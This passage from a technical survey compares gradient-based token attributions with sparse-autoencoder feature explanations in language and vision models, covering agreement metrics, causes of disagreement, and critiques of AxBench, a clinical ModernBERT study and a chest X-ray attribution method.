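The column totals equal the features' contributions only if the tokens' contributions add up to each activation, as they do in the example. In a real transformer, biases also add to the activations, and normalisation layers make much of gradient times input cancel out. A column can therefore add up to far less than its feature contributes. Using AttnLRP for both factors should reduce this loss.

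Integrated gradients satisfy a similar equation only if one multiplies the two slopes at each step before averaging. Suppose a feature responds to a token only in the first half of the path, the target responds to the feature only in the second half, and each slope is 1 when it is not 0. The average product is 0 because the two slopes are never both nonzero. Averaging each slope before multiplying gives 0.25, even though the effect never reaches the output. Combining separate integrated-gradient scores for the two links can therefore create a mismatch even when each score is correct.

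### Three ways to measure agreement

One test is overlap. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and let $S_k$ be the $k$ tokens that contribute most to the features with the largest effects. Then

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k \cap S_k|}{k}.$$

For a prompt of $n$ tokens, random scores give an average overlap of $k/n$. In the example, the top token is "not" and the top feature is "negated praise". The token that contributes most to that feature is "good", so the overlap at $k = 1$ is 0. At $k = 2$, the overlap is 1 if the other words have no influence.

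Rank correlation uses all the tokens. It compares the ranking by the sum of absolute values in each token's row, which is 4 for "good" and 1 for "not", with the ranking by absolute token score, which is 0 for "good" and 1 for "not". The two rankings are opposite, so the correlation is −1. If the review were "The film was not good" and the first three words scored 0 in both lists, the Spearman correlation would be 0.40, although the scores for "not" and "good" would be unchanged. Long prompts with many unimportant words can therefore produce respectable correlations even when the rankings disagree on the important words.

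Summing the signed entries would make the comparison uninformative. With every feature included, the sum equals the token's score minus $r_i$, so the two lists would agree almost perfectly whenever little passes through the reconstruction error, even if the dictionary's features were meaningless.

In the remaining test, a person or language model reads the highlighted text and picks the label that fits it best from a list of five. One label describes a feature with a large effect on the target, and the other four describe features that are active in the same prompt but barely affect the target. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The labels should describe what activates a feature, because a label for what it promotes might not match the highlighted text even when the two explanations agree. In the anatomy example, "flexion" might activate a feature labeled "knee" after the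 word it promotes.

The overlap and label tests require choosing top features, and activation is a poor way to rank them. Shu and colleagues found that the more active half of the features overlapped by 89.9% across different questions about the same passage. An attribution that correctly shifted to another part of the passage when the question changed would still have to match nearly the same features. Ranking features by their estimated effect on the output avoids this problem. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, feature sets chosen this way also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights.

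Token detectors agree with almost any attribution, so it would help to report agreement separately for them and for context-dependent features. The weight comparison Liu and Deng used is one way to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

### Why tokens and features can disagree

When the two explanations disagree, the first step is to replace the disputed token and measure the target again. This shows whether the token's score was roughly right, but it does not explain the disagreement, which can have several causes.

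| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A low-scoring token has large entries with opposite signs | Ablate one of the features and score the token again |
| Attention patterns | A token matters but contributes little to any feature when attention is frozen | Replace the token with attention free, then with attention frozen |
| A feature of context | An influential feature receives a little from many tokens | Replace the tokens as a group |
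| A feature of absence | No token explains why a feature is active | Insert what is missing |
| Reconstruction error | $r_i$ makes up most of the token's score | Restore the original error after replacing the token |
| Artefact in the token scores | Replacing a high-scoring token barely changes the target | Try another attribution method or baseline |

To measure cancellation, divide the absolute value of a token's total by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The ratio is 0 for "good", whose entries cancel completely, and 1 for "not", whose entries don't cancel at all. In the example, ablating "negated praise" raises the score of "good" from 0 to 2, which confirms that this feature had cancelled the other feature's contribution.

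Attention causes a mismatch mainly when the two methods treat it differently. An ordinary gradient includes a token's influence on where heads attend, but a standard attribution graph leaves it out. This may be why "National" had so little influence in the acronym example. If replacing "capital" in "The capital of France is" lowers the target by 1.5 normally but by only 0.2 when every head keeps its original attention weights, about 1.3 of the effect depends on changes in attention. Comparing gradients with and without frozen attention takes less compute but can miss this effect if the softmax has saturated.

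A context feature can dominate the output even when no single token has a high score. If each of 40 French words adds 0.1 to a feature for French text, and each unit of the feature raises the target by 1, the feature contributes 4 but each word scores only 0.1. A name that scores 0.5 would top the token list, although the language of the passage matters eight times as much. Redundant words such as "superb" and "excellent" can also have small individual scores and a large joint effect, but plain gradients give those two words a total of 0, while the French words' scores add up to their joint effect.

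The effects of absent tokens are harder to detect, because attribution can score only tokens that are in the prompt. For example, a feature might be active because a quotation has not yet closed. The opening quotation mark may receive some attribution, but adding the closing mark and checking whether the feature turns off is a more direct test. A token can also keep a feature inactive, as familiar names do with the features behind "can't answer" responses. Replacing the name and checking which features become active reveals this effect, which the table records as zero.

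The table shows whether reconstruction error explains a mismatch. If a token scores 1.5, and its entries add up to 0.2 without large values that cancel, the other 1.3 passes through the error, and no choice of top features could account for the score. A larger dictionary or one from another training run might account for it. If so, the original mismatch came from gaps in the first dictionary.

Artefacts such as high scores on attention sinks require more care. When a sink token is replaced, another token can take over its role, so a small measured effect does not prove that the sink token did nothing in the original prompt. Redundancy creates the same ambiguity. Replacing the token together with its likely substitutes helps separate these cases from a score that is wrong.

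### Gradients and SAEs on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known benchmark to include both kinds of method, but it does not measure whether they agree. It tests how well various methods detect 500 concepts in text, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers took the concepts from the labels of SAE features and had GPT-4o mini write passages containing each one. Some passages without the concept were difficult cases that used a related word in another sense.

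The researchers used each method to score every token, then combined the token scores into one score per passage. They used AUROC to measure how well the passage scores separated passages with the concept from those without it.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled passages | 0.917 |
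| Word counts alone | 0.914 |
| SAE feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.246 |

Both gradient methods scored below the chance AUROC of 0.5. Reversing the gradient-times-input scores would raise their AUROC to 0.754, above that of the SAE features chosen by label. These scores therefore contained information about the concepts, but were inversely related to them.

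The implementation may explain this. Despite its name, the method as described in the paper sums the absolute values of the gradient and never multiplies by the input, so the scores measure sensitivity and have no sign. A passage could score highly because a small change to it would affect the detector, even if the concept was absent. The integrated gradients method also used the embedding of a space as the baseline for activations from layers 10 to 31, although an embedding is not a typical activation at those layers.

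More importantly, Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise each concept and took gradients of that classifier with respect to the model's hidden activations, so the scores do not measure how input tokens affect what Gemma writes next. The benchmark also compares each method only with the concept labels, not with the other methods, so two detectors could have the same AUROC and highlight entirely different words.

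Choosing an SAE feature with the help of labelled passages raised the average from 0.695 to 0.917, so the feature whose label named the concept was often not the best one for detecting it. If a feature's label does not fit the highlighted text, the label may be wrong rather than the attribution or the feature. Word counts did almost as well as the better-chosen features, which suggests that this test requires little understanding of context.

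On the benchmark's separate steering task, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that SAEs with better-chosen labels came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still did worse than prompting.

### Passing feature scores back to tokens

Instead of comparing the two explanations, one can combine them. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* does this for ModernBERT, a language model that the researchers trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from text generated from clinical records. They put an SAE on the model's last layer, scored its features and carried the scores back to the input with

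$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\, \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k},$$

where $x_k$ is one input entry and $\psi_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. If $\psi_i$ is the slope of the target with respect to the feature, this is the chain rule without the error term. If $\psi_i$ is the feature's contribution, which already includes its activation, the most active features get too much weight. In the "not good" example, using the contributions +2 and −3 as $\psi$ and multiplying by the input would give "good" a score of −2 and "not" a score of −3, instead of 0 and −1.

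The researchers tested whether explanations stayed stable under small input changes that didn't change the predicted class. Relative input stability is the largest ratio of the proportional change in the explanation to the proportional change in the input, so lower values are better. Relative output stability divides by the change in the output instead.

The largest gains came from a network trained to produce a single explanation from six attribution methods. In the task of distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, adding the SAE lowered this network's input stability value from 5.05 to 1.62 for the Alzheimer's class and from 5.07 to 1.00 for the healthy class. The output stability values fell from about 16.4 to 12.9 and 12.3, respectively. On records from a second group of patients, the input values with the SAE were even lower, at 0.68 and 0.47. With three diagnoses to choose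 from, however, the input values for the second group were between 4.9 and 5.8.

Adding the SAE hardly changed the results for the standard gradient methods. For gradient times activation, the input value for the Alzheimer's class was 5.61 without the SAE and 5.63 with it, and integrated gradients also stayed near 5.6. The network that improved was trained to optimize both stability measures, so its gains do not show that sparse features generally make attributions more stable.

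Stability also differs from faithfulness and agreement, since an explanation that gave every prompt the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. In another test, the researchers gave the most highly scored half of the text to ChatGPT-5.1 and asked for an interpretation. Without the SAE, the interpretation focused on task artefacts, such as instruction counts. With the SAE, it focused on signs of cognitive impairment and demographic risk factors. This is evidence that the explanation with the SAE was more plausible, but the one without it was more faithful if the classifier relied on the artefacts.

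### Weighting image attributions by SAE features

Research on images comes closer to testing whether features improve an attribution's faithfulness. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) modifies TransMM, which scores image patches by combining attention weights with gradients. For each patch, the modified method multiplies each SAE feature's activation by the gradient along that feature's direction, then sums the products. It gives patches with unusually high totals more weight in the attention maps and those with unusually low totals less.

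Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet photographs. One measure removes random sets of patches and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in the model's output. A control shuffles the SAE's decoder, which pairs each activation with another feature's direction.

| Images | TransMM alone | With SAE features | With shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
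| Endoscopy | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The real features also did best on two other measures for all three datasets. On a deletion test, the area under the curve fell by 10.8% for X-rays, 3.5% for ImageNet and 1.8% for endoscopy, though the endoscopy difference was not statistically significant. In validation experiments, multiplying activations by gradients generally worked better than using either alone. This fits the distinction between a feature that is active and one that contributes to the output.

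Šula concludes that the features' meaning is essential, because shuffling them removed most or all of the gain. The algebra suggests a simpler explanation. The supplement to *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a paper on the same method, shows that adding up the feature scores at a patch gives

$$\sum_j z_j\,(g \cdot d_j) = g \cdot \sum_j z_j\, d_j = g \cdot \hat{h},$$

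where $g$ is the gradient at that patch and $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction without its constant term. The individual features disappear from the total. Any dictionary with the same reconstruction would produce the same scores, whatever its features meant.

Shuffling the decoder changes both the reconstruction and the features' meanings, so the control cannot separate the two effects. A comparison with $g \cdot h$, gradient times the original activation, is more informative and needs no dictionary. Apart from the constant term, this score differs from the dictionary-based score only by $g \cdot e$, the part that passes through the reconstruction error. For example, with an activation of (4, 2), a reconstruction of (4, 0) and a gradient of (0.5, 1), the score is 4 using the original activation and 2 using the reconstruction. The dictionary can therefore improve the patch scores only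 if leaving out the error helps.

Individual features can still explain why the method changed a particular score. In the supplement's examples, one feature responds to text and watermarks and lowers the scores of patches with text in photographs of an odometer and a photocopier. Another responds to faces and lowers the score of a face in a photograph that the model classified as a lab coat. In these cases, the original heatmap and the features disagreed, and the features give a reason to prefer the new scores. However, other influential features respond only to edges or changes in colour and don't match a clear concept.

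Šula also describes earlier work that checks a heatmap by identifying the features active in a highlighted region, changing them and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. The same procedure would work for text. It tests agreement more directly than looking for a plausible label, because a feature that is active in the right place but has no effect would fail the test.

### How few direct measurements there are

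AxBench compares detectors with labels, the clinical results are about stability, and the vision results are about the faithfulness of patch scores. The closest studies of language models test one link at a time.

The evidence is stronger for the link from features to outputs. In the ablations by Guo and colleagues, the gradient nearly always predicted the direction of a single feature's effect, so the slopes $s_{t,j}$ usually have the right sign. This does not show that the token contributions $c_{i,t,j}$ are right, and an error in either the slope or the contribution changes the table entry.

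Xie and Al-Moubayed reported in October 2026 that they knew of no earlier work examining whether attribution methods rank SAE features faithfully. This is slightly too strong, since Marks and colleagues compared estimated and measured feature effects on 30 prompts in 2024, but there has been little work on the question. Xie and Al-Moubayed's test on edited reviews comes closest to connecting known words with highly scored features, and the connection was much clearer for inserted words than for deleted ones. Because the test starts from words the researchers changed rather than words an attribution method had highlighted, it does not measure how often a prompt's highest-scoring tokens are the ones behind its most influential features.
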